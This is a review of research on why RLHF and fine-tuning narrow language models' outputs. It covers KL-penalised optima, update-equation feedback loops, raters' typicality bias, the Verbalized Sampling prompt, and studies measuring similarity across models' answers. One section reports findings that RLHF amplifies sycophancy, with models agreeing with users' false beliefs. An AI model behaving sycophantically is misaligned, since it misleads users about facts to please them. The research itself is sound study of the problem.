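| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best test rewards, and its forward version gave the most distinct answers. But this was a limited test of whether MARA prevents collapse, because GRPO and RLOO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse version's lead over RLOO is weak evidence of a real difference. Embedding diversity fell under every method and was lowest under the reverse version of MARA.

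They also tried MARA on a model that designs drug molecules. On one task it found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, against 6,569 for the standard method, but the molecules were no more varied in their overall structure. This fits how MARA works. It evens out the probabilities of individual outputs, so two paraphrases of one story count as two good answers, just as two different stories do.

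A further risk comes from the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA amounts to relaxing the KL penalty for high-scoring answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Gao and colleagues had attributed over-optimisation to unfamiliar answers of much the same kind. A program that checks answers is less exposed to this problem than a learned reward model.

### Collapse during training

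The formulas so far describe where training would end, but another explanation of collapse starts from the individual update. In the forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) considered a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. PPO adjusts each word's raw score by its advantage, the reward minus the reward the model currently expects.

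Suppose "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. Both words start at 50% probability, and the expected reward starts at zero. When the model samples "wedding", the word's advantage is 1, and its probability rises to 73%. The expected reward is now 1, so when the model samples "party", that word's advantage is −0.5, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The expected reward then drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, and its probability rises to 88%. With further training, the probability of "wedding" keeps rising toward 100%, although it is only modestly better than "party".

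TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn proposed comparing each reward with the reward expected for that particular word. Once the model has learned what "wedding" earns, the reward matches the expectation and the word's score stops rising. In the example, its probability settles at about 62%. They tested the idea on a small model playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. PPO quickly settled on alternating between cooperation and defection, which was the best strategy. Their method kept a mixture, but results varied between runs and the model may have been drifting towards choosing at random.

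A commenter objected that the swings in expected reward came from an unrealistically high learning rate and were not the cause of collapse. The commenter was right that the swings were not the cause. Even with a perfectly accurate expected reward, "wedding" has a positive advantage as long as "party" has any probability, so its score keeps rising, though more slowly. The underlying cause is the absence of a penalty, as in Korbak and colleagues' analysis. According to a footnote to *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, TurnTrout blamed RLHF for collapse in language models when drafting the argument, but had since come to think it less responsible.

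Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, found a feedback loop that can operate even between equally good answers. They analysed a model that adjusts a separate raw score for each possible outcome so as to raise the average reward. Write p for an outcome's current probability and a for its advantage. The log-ratio of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

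p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j).

The training update weights each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the model samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains more probability, which makes its next update even larger.

A small case shows the size of the effect. Suppose two right answers, A and B, earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The model starts at 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% for the wrong answer. Solving the equations gives this path:

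| Wrong | A | B | A's share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 93% |

Most of the imbalance appears while the model is still learning to avoid the wrong answer. Afterwards, both advantages are close to zero and the drift slows but never stops. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that, without a KL penalty, a model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

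This could explain why the collapsed runs in the 1-or-2 experiment settled on different numbers. The two numbers had equal rewards, so the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them in every run. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the reference model favoured, and the rest on 2. They cannot all have reached that optimum, so something during training must have determined which number each run settled on.

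The proof by Sinha and colleagues is narrower than their claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation or algorithm. The objective they analysed has no KL term. Adding one pulls the ratio of two answers' probabilities back towards its value in the reference model, and the pull strengthens as the ratio moves away from that value, although it is weak at β = 0.001. The algorithm also matters. Under the natural policy gradient, another standard update, the log of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in rewards, so equally rewarded answers would keep their ratio.

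Their experiments still suggest that the loop matters in practice. They divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the current group of samples, which cancels the multiplication by probability. They then trained language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model recovered.

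| Task | GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Both methods used a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not preserve coverage. But dividing by frequency also changes the optimum, making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward when there is no KL penalty. The gains therefore do not show how much of GRPO's narrowness came from the feedback loop. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for causal graphs but hard for essays.

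### Nonzero probability is not diversity

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a formal reply to the claim that the objective causes collapse, for the case where answers are either right or wrong. For any KL penalty weight β above zero, the optimum gives some probability to every text that the reference model could produce. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among right answers unchanged. In this setting, the KL penalty selects the distribution closest to the reference model among all those that are always right.

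The first property guarantees very little variety. If one answer is e^100 times more likely than another, the second still has a positive probability, but a user who drew a billion answers would have a chance of roughly 4 in 10^35 of seeing it. Diversity in practice depends on whether good answers appear within the number of samples someone will actually draw.

The second property is more substantial, but it holds only when correct answers have exactly equal rewards. A learned reward model almost never gives two texts the same score, and at low β even tiny score differences dominate. The theory therefore predicts a sharper loss of variety under learned rewards with a weak penalty than under verifiable rewards.

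Dymetman also calculated that β = 0.23 is enough to make the optimum right 90% of the time when the reference model is right 10% of the time. By the same formula, the optimum is right 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β further to 0.001 would add almost no accuracy at the optimum. A developer might still choose so low a value because a weaker penalty lets the model move faster during training, an effect the optimum does not describe.

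### From the optimum to a real training run

Developers stop training long before the optimum, and the KL roughly indicates how much this limits collapse. Collapsing onto a single text produces a KL equal to minus the logarithm of that text's reference probability, which is about 69 for a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half. If the best answer to every prompt were like this, a run that stopped at an average KL of 10 could have collapsed completely on at most about one prompt in seven.

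Other kinds of collapse require much less KL divergence from the reference model. Settling on the cat name Misty requires only 1.61. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's stories ends with a wedding, making every story end that way requires log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the stories can otherwise stay as varied as the reference model's wedding stories. Early stopping therefore preserves variety in the exact wording of long answers far better than variety in short choices, plots or opinions.

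A limited model may also be unable to reach the optimum. Dymetman illustrated this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as right when the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are right. The model could see only the previous token when choosing the next one, so it chose the third without seeing the first. It could not produce the right sequences in their original proportions, but it could be right by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. The same model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution, but only by producing more wrong sequences, which the objective penalises too heavily at low β.

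Current language models can look back over long texts, so they do not have this handicap. Dymetman argues that they face a similar difficulty, because memorising one right answer is easier than spreading probability correctly over all of them, which requires coordinated changes at every branching point. The toy model illustrates the argument but does not show how large the effect is in large models.

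A model that can represent the optimum may still fail to reach it. Dymetman repeated the toy experiment with a model that could see both previous tokens, using exact gradients and no sampling noise. At low β the model still collapsed, because the early updates favoured accuracy so strongly that it settled on a few sequences before it could approach the optimum. Starting from a solution already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, even though the final objective was the same. This kind of failure is also compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty lowered diversity.

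## How raters' taste for familiar text narrows outputs, 2025 to 2026

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined the source of the rewards, which explanations based on the training objective leave out. They argued that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that reward models learn this preference. On this account, even a perfect reward model and a perfect training algorithm would produce mode collapse, because the cause lies in the raters' comparisons.

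### From familiarity to collapse

The argument starts from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues used the log-probability that a base model gives to a text, which is higher for more conventional writing. They then split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α log ρ(y)

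Here u is the true quality of answer y, ρ is the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, an answer's probability is proportional to ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β). The bias term contributes a factor of exp(α log ρ(y)/β), which equals ρ(y)^(α/β), so

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β).

Without the bias, the exponent is 1 and two equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Any positive α shifts that ratio further toward the more common answer.

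Suppose a model names a grey cat Ash 60% of the time and Smoke 40% of the time, and the two names are equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. Raising 0.6 and 0.4 to the sixth power gives about 0.047 and 0.004, which rescale to 92% and 8%. The result depends on β as much as on the raters:

| β | Exponent | Ash | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 92% | 8% |
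| 0.05 | 11 | 99% | 1% |

Zhang and colleagues called raters' bias toward familiar text a more fundamental cause of mode collapse than the training algorithm. Their formula doesn't support that ranking, because the narrowing depends only on the ratio of the bias's strength (α) to the strength of the KL penalty (β). The same raters do little harm under a strong penalty but cause near-total collapse under a weak one.

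The derivation also uses the same model to set the KL penalty and to measure familiarity. In practice, the KL penalty usually keeps training close to the SFT model, while familiarity is better measured with the base model. The optimum is then proportional to the SFT model's probability times the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. It still favours typical text, but it is no longer a sharpened version of a single distribution.

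### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under the base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

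An earlier version of *Verbalized Sampling* reports that moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above it raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence, because they did not match these pairs for quality, and better answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one dataset, so that result cannot directly reflect human psychology.

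Even the HelpSteer estimate may partly reflect real differences in quality, because clear, well-organised text is both easier to predict and more helpful, and matching on correctness does not remove that overlap. The estimate may also reflect other biases. Lambert lists several that affect preference data, including a taste for longer answers, certain formatting and particular openings.

Another problem is that the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the regression used the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, such as a short name, but for a 100-token answer the average is a hundredth of the total. In that case, α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

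The measured bias can still matter for long answers, but it predicts severe narrowing of one-word answers and much milder narrowing of essays. With Llama as the base model, an advantage of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. At β = 0.1, that gap makes the more familiar answer about 33 times likelier than it would otherwise be. But if both answers have 100 tokens, the same difference in familiarity already makes one of them about e^62 times likelier under the base model, so the bias adds little to the existing imbalance between exact wordings. Essays could narrow more if raters also respond to the familiarity of an idea separately from its wording, which the regression did not test.

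### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues proposed a prompt, Verbalized Sampling (VS), instead of new training. The user asks the model for several answers, typically five, each with a probability, and tells it to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its unlikely tail. The user or a program then draws one of the answers.

Asking for several responses at once might help even if a model is so collapsed that it gives the same output every time it gets a given prompt. Asked for a joke about coffee, such a model always tells the same one. Asked for five jokes, it always writes the same list, but a program that picks from the list at random will deliver five different jokes, each 20% of the time. If the model also states a probability for each joke, the program can weight its picks, and in principle the results can match the reference model's distribution.

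The proof of that last step assumes that the model lists every possible answer and gives each one's reference probability correctly. Any error in those probabilities carries over to the result. The proof shows what the format allows, but it doesn't establish whether real models give useful probabilities.

The researchers tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes, using models from several companies. They measured diversity with embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. In a separate study with one model per task, people rated how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

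| Task | Prompt | Diversity | Quality | Human-rated difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | One answer | 11.4 | 61.9 | 1.90 |
| Poems | Plain list | 18.3 | 61.2 | 2.07 |
| Poems | VS | 21.9 | 61.0 | 2.39 |
| Stories | One answer | 22.2 | 59.3 | 2.74 |
| Stories | Plain list | 29.6 | 56.9 | 2.76 |
| Stories | VS | 34.7 | 56.5 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | One answer | 30.0 | 84.0 | 1.83 |
| Jokes | Plain list | 58.8 | 82.8 | 2.93 |
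| Jokes | VS | 62.5 | 82.8 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling (VS) raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer, but lowered quality by one to three points. A variant that told the model to think step by step first did better on poems, scoring 25.8 for diversity and 64.7 for quality. Raising the temperature increased diversity further, so the two methods can be combined.

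The prompt did not noticeably weaken safety training. Six models refused 97.5% of 353 harmful requests under VS, compared with 98.2% under ordinary prompting. Accuracy on 300 factual questions was also about the same, at 33% and 31%. The main practical drawback is that the model must write several answers when the user may want only one.

Zhang and colleagues reported that more capable models benefit more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison covers only two pairs of models, which gave opposite results with the basic prompt. On poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini 6.4. GPT-4.1 also lost slightly more quality than GPT-4.1-mini. The trend is clearer for the step-by-step variant, where both larger models gained at least 15 points and both smaller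 ones about 7.

### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

Much of VS's benefit comes from asking for a list. In the table, a plain list achieves about 60% of the diversity gain for stories, two thirds for poems and almost 90% for jokes. On questions with many right answers, single answers covered 10% of the possibilities, plain lists 64% and VS 67%.

The best evidence that a model's stated probabilities are informative comes from a small test on US states. Asked 100 times to name a state, Claude 4 Sonnet gave California 95 times. When the researchers asked for all the states with probabilities and averaged ten trials, the probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The divergence was 0.44 for a plain list of all 50 states, which gives each the same weight. The researchers described the test as a toy task.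 *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the researchers checked the stated probabilities only on closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages.

For open-ended writing, the probabilities a model states cannot be literal. In one published example, five coffee jokes have stated probabilities between 6% and 15%, but a varied model would be very unlikely to produce any exact wording that often. The researchers also did not use these numbers to choose answers in the creative-writing tests, because they scored all the candidates.

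The stated probabilities did affect which reply was chosen in a test that simulated people being asked to donate to charity. The researchers compared simulated and real donations using a statistic that is zero when the two distributions match. It averaged 0.39 with ordinary prompting, 0.25 when a program drew replies according to their stated probabilities, and 0.20 when it drew them with equal probability. The last two set-ups also fixed the number of candidates differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using the stated probabilities, but there is no sign that using them helped.

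When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only for answers with a probability below some threshold, its answers became more diverse as they lowered the threshold. The probabilities may therefore be more useful as an instruction than as estimates, because a model can give unusual answers on request even if it can't accurately estimate how unusual they are.

Independent results are mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original VS prompt with an existing prompt that asks for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the simpler prompt covered 92% of the possibilities with Llama 8B, compared with 89% for VS. With GPT-4o, it covered 93%, compared with 78% for VS. Adding a request for probabilities to the simpler prompt helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o.

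Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave more support to the underlying idea. They used GPT-4o to predict how Americans answered 100 opinion-survey questions. One method simulated 100 people with different personas and counted their answers. The other asked once for the whole distribution of answers. The error, measured as total variation distance (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap), was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the single description. VS performed about as well as the single description. Part of the problem was that the simulated people's answers barely varied. When the researchers repeated a question 50 times with the same persona, 57% of the persona–question pairs produced the same answer every time.

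Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found an extreme case of the same gap in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model could usually state a requested distribution correctly, but when told to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a 68% probability. The best prompt or sampling change they tried removed only 19% of the error. A model like this should state the distribution and have a program sample from it.

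A model's stated confidence that its answer is correct is unreliable. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a finding that models mostly state confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared stated probabilities with the frequencies of repeated answers. Which is better calibrated seems to depend on the model, since the frequencies were better for GPT-4.1-mini and the stated probabilities were better for GPT-5.4-nano.

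VS also does not recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) used the VS prompt on three model families and got still more diversity by restoring some layers to their state before post-training.

### Raters who disagree

Raters share a typicality bias, but they also disagree with one another, and a standard reward model gives each answer one score, whoever judged it. If 60% of raters firmly prefer one answer and 40% firmly prefer the other, the pooled votes look the same as if every rater slightly preferred the first. The score therefore doesn't show that raters were split, and training on it with a weak KL penalty then produces preference collapse.

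Pooling raters' comparisons can even favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the raters prefer blunt feedback on their writing and half prefer gentle feedback. Each rater values their preferred style at 2, a mixture of the two at 1.5 and the other style at 0. By the usual formula for comparisons, the mixture beats blunt feedback 38% of the time among raters who prefer bluntness and 82% of the time among the rest, or about 60% of the time overall. It beats gentle feedback equally often.

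A single set of scores fits these votes exactly and puts the mixture about 0.4 above both alternatives. If the reference model produces the three styles equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the mixture 96% of the time and each of the others less than 2%. The mixture may be a sensible default for an unknown user, but most of the variety is lost, even though none of these raters prefers familiar text. Separate reward models for the two groups would each have ranked a different style first.

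### How the same process amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, traced another bias from the raters to the finished model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. Using the same optimum, they found that training increases sycophancy on a prompt when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for the reference model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. When the KL penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing the average rewards.

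A slight bias among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer any agreeing answer to any correction. The reward gap is about 0.2. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy agrees 76% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it agrees 96% of the time. If the reference model almost never agreed, training would have little to amplify.

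Raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without making the average reward favour it, because the reward reflects the strength of a preference as well as its direction. If agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and so is the average reward gap. Shapira and colleagues proved that these two averages always have the same sign if a single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. The signs can differ if no single set can, as may happen when a pool mixes groups with different tastes. When the KL penalty is weak, however, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones.

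To measure how often public reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether this gap predicts behaviour. Picking from more samples made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT starting model. RLHF therefore amplifies whichever response the reward favours, which on most of these prompts was correction rather than agreement.

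Sycophancy can narrow the answers each user sees without reducing variety across prompts, so some diversity measures would miss it. For example, two users with opposite beliefs may get opposite answers, each hearing only their own side. Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters' bias toward agreement is strongest when they wrote the prompt themselves, since a rater who shares the prompt's mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that repeat it, but they did not test this. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would stop training from amplifying sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it.

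### Testing the data explanation

A direct test of typicality bias would change only the raters' comparisons used in training. If raters had no taste for familiar text, α would be zero and collapse should be milder. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model this way. They support their explanation with a regression and a successful prompt, but the prompt's success does not show what caused the collapse, because asking for a list should help any collapsed model that can still write five different items.

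Outputs would probably still narrow with unbiased raters, because the raters would disagree and slightly prefer some answers to others, and training with a weak penalty would magnify those differences.

The data explanation has more trouble accounting for the variety that models lose before they see any comparisons. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models at successive stages. Diversity was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 10.8 after preference training with DPO, so about 70% of the fall came during SFT. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which had only SFT, according to public descriptions. When they asked for random draws from simple distributions, the average error was 0.20 for the base model and 0.45 for the tuned one.

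Raters' tastes could still affect an SFT model indirectly. The people who write demonstrations may also favour conventional answers, and developers often take demonstrations from preference-trained models. But the formula with α and β does not describe these effects, because SFT has neither a reward nor a KL penalty. For the Tülu models, typicality bias can explain through this formula at most the later drop from 20.8 to 10.8, and pooled votes, other rater biases and the training algorithm would also account for part of that drop.

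## How alike current models' answers are, and how to measure it, 2025 to 2026

If raters everywhere prefer familiar text, models from competing companies should drift towards the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how far this has happened. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, for things like stories, slogans and ideas, and picked 100 for testing. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

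### Repetition within and between models

The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model to each request, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They then measured the similarity between the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

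Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, but this is weaker evidence because Alibaba made both.

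In the best-known example, the 25 models wrote 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two groups in a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings, the larger centred on "time is a river" and the smaller on "time is a weaver".

### What counts as similar

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a chatbot's tone, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. They took answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them and measured the similarity between pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

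Some convergence remains after this correction. When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the scores for unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than it implied. In a newer set of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% of answers used a river. The average similarity between answers from the same model was still about 0.8. But time was one of the least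 varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures overstate how alike models' answers are in general.

Neither group compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since antiquity, and human writers might favour that comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

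### Reward models where raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the systems that score answers can recognise several good ones. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and, for each of 500 pairs of answers, 25 human judgements of which was better. They compared these with scores from six reward models and from four model judges, which are language models prompted to grade answers.

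The scores matched the average human rating less well when the researchers looked only at answers of similar quality or only at answers that raters disagreed about. If a reward model gives unequal scores to answers that people like equally, training with a weak KL penalty will favour the highest-scoring answer even though people don't prefer it.

Part of the drop in correlation is probably a statistical effect. Correlations shrink when the items being compared vary less, just as height predicts weight poorly among people of about the same height. Selecting answers of similar quality reduces this variation by design, and selecting disputed answers may also reduce it, since their average ratings tend to fall in the middle of the scale. The result shows that reward models are unreliable at comparing good answers, but not that their errors are larger there than usual.

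### Causes other than RLHF

Preference training could make different companies' models alike if their raters have the same tastes. Overlapping pretraining text, or training one model on another's answers, could have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues did not settle on a cause because developers keep the details of their training private.

Open models give some evidence that training on the same text makes models' outputs more alike. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, two families of base models that different organisations trained on the same text collection, the Pile. The similarity of their outputs was 0.35 above the reference level, although they use different tokenisers and training recipes. For Pythia and Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was only 0.05 to 0.10. RLHF cannot explain the similarity between Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, because neither was trained with it.

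Commercial models also seem to share sources. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned production models from three companies reproduced passages from largely the same books, and their recall rates correlated at 0.90 or higher. This is good evidence that their training data overlap, but models that recite the same book won't necessarily invent the same slogan.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that a few words in an assistant's style were enough to make three base models strongly favour one metaphor, without any post-training. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced continuations ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the opening, Llama compared time to a river 87% of the time. OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief 85% and 76% of the time, respectively.

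The researchers next fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. The fine-tuned model again produced certain metaphors especially often for most of the five topics tested. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the river metaphor still appeared in 48% of answers. Fortier and colleagues concluded that SFT can reveal or amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their own results contradict the claim that SFT cannot introduce it, because the model learned an implausible metaphor once they had included five to seven copies of it. Commercial SFT datasets are far larger and could easily repeat an idea that often.

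The base models may also have learned habits from other companies' assistants. Developers trained all three after chatbot answers had spread across the web, and "Sure! Happy to help." may cue a model to imitate those answers. Repeating the test on a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT would help to distinguish habits learned from chatbots from older human ones.

### Randomness, games and poems

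*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models of two sizes with four post-trained versions of each.

The first task was to give a random integer from 0 to 10. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models' most common answer was already 7, so post-training magnified an existing preference.

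When asked for ten random integers, the post-trained models most often gave a list with no repeats. A random sequence of this kind typically has three repeats, and has none only about once in 650 tries. The base models came much closer to random. Counting how often each number appeared would have missed the fault, because a list of ten different numbers looks well spread.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that could see their probabilities and chose the best reply for the current round. A predictable player loses to such an opponent. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models. In hide-and-seek, the model chose among seven hiding places.

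| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in both games. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

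People compared four-line poems by the base model and two post-trained models. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on each of the four topics, but it never won for pleasantness and won only once when people chose the poem they preferred. Preference was almost unrelated to originality (rank correlation −0.08) but rose with pleasantness (0.34). Training on such preferences would reward pleasant verse and do little to reward originality. The comparison was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

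### Counting useful alternatives

Measures based on embeddings can count a paraphrase as a new answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) instead counts two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs to train a classifier, which agreed with their labels on 79% of another 100 pairs.

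The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which 1,000 come from real chatbot users. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten answers from each of 20 post-trained models. They calculated a utility score out of 10, in which a repeated answer scores zero and each later answer counts 0.8 times as much as the one before.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
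| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

A model that gave one perfect answer and then repeated it nine times would have a utility of about 2.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher. Smaller models generally gave more distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. But the most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, had a lower utility than GPT-4o because many of its answers were poor.

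Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and as a group their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published samples. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledged that they were comparing a group with a single model, and that any one person would probably give the same answer every time. The benchmark includes no base models, so it cannot show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

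In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained models, counting variety only among usable answers. They turned 108 programming problems into open-ended tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. A program counted as usable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if all their results matched, even if their code differed.

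This rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose a base model writes 32 different programs, of which only 4 run. A preference-tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 24 run. Those 24 do only 10 different things, while the 8 broken programs all differ.

| Measure | Base model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different programs, working or not | 32 of 32 | 18 of 32 |
| Different programs as a share of working ones | 100% | 42% |
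| Different working programs | 4 of 32 | 10 of 32 |

The base model does better on the first two measures, but the other model produces more than twice as many working ideas.

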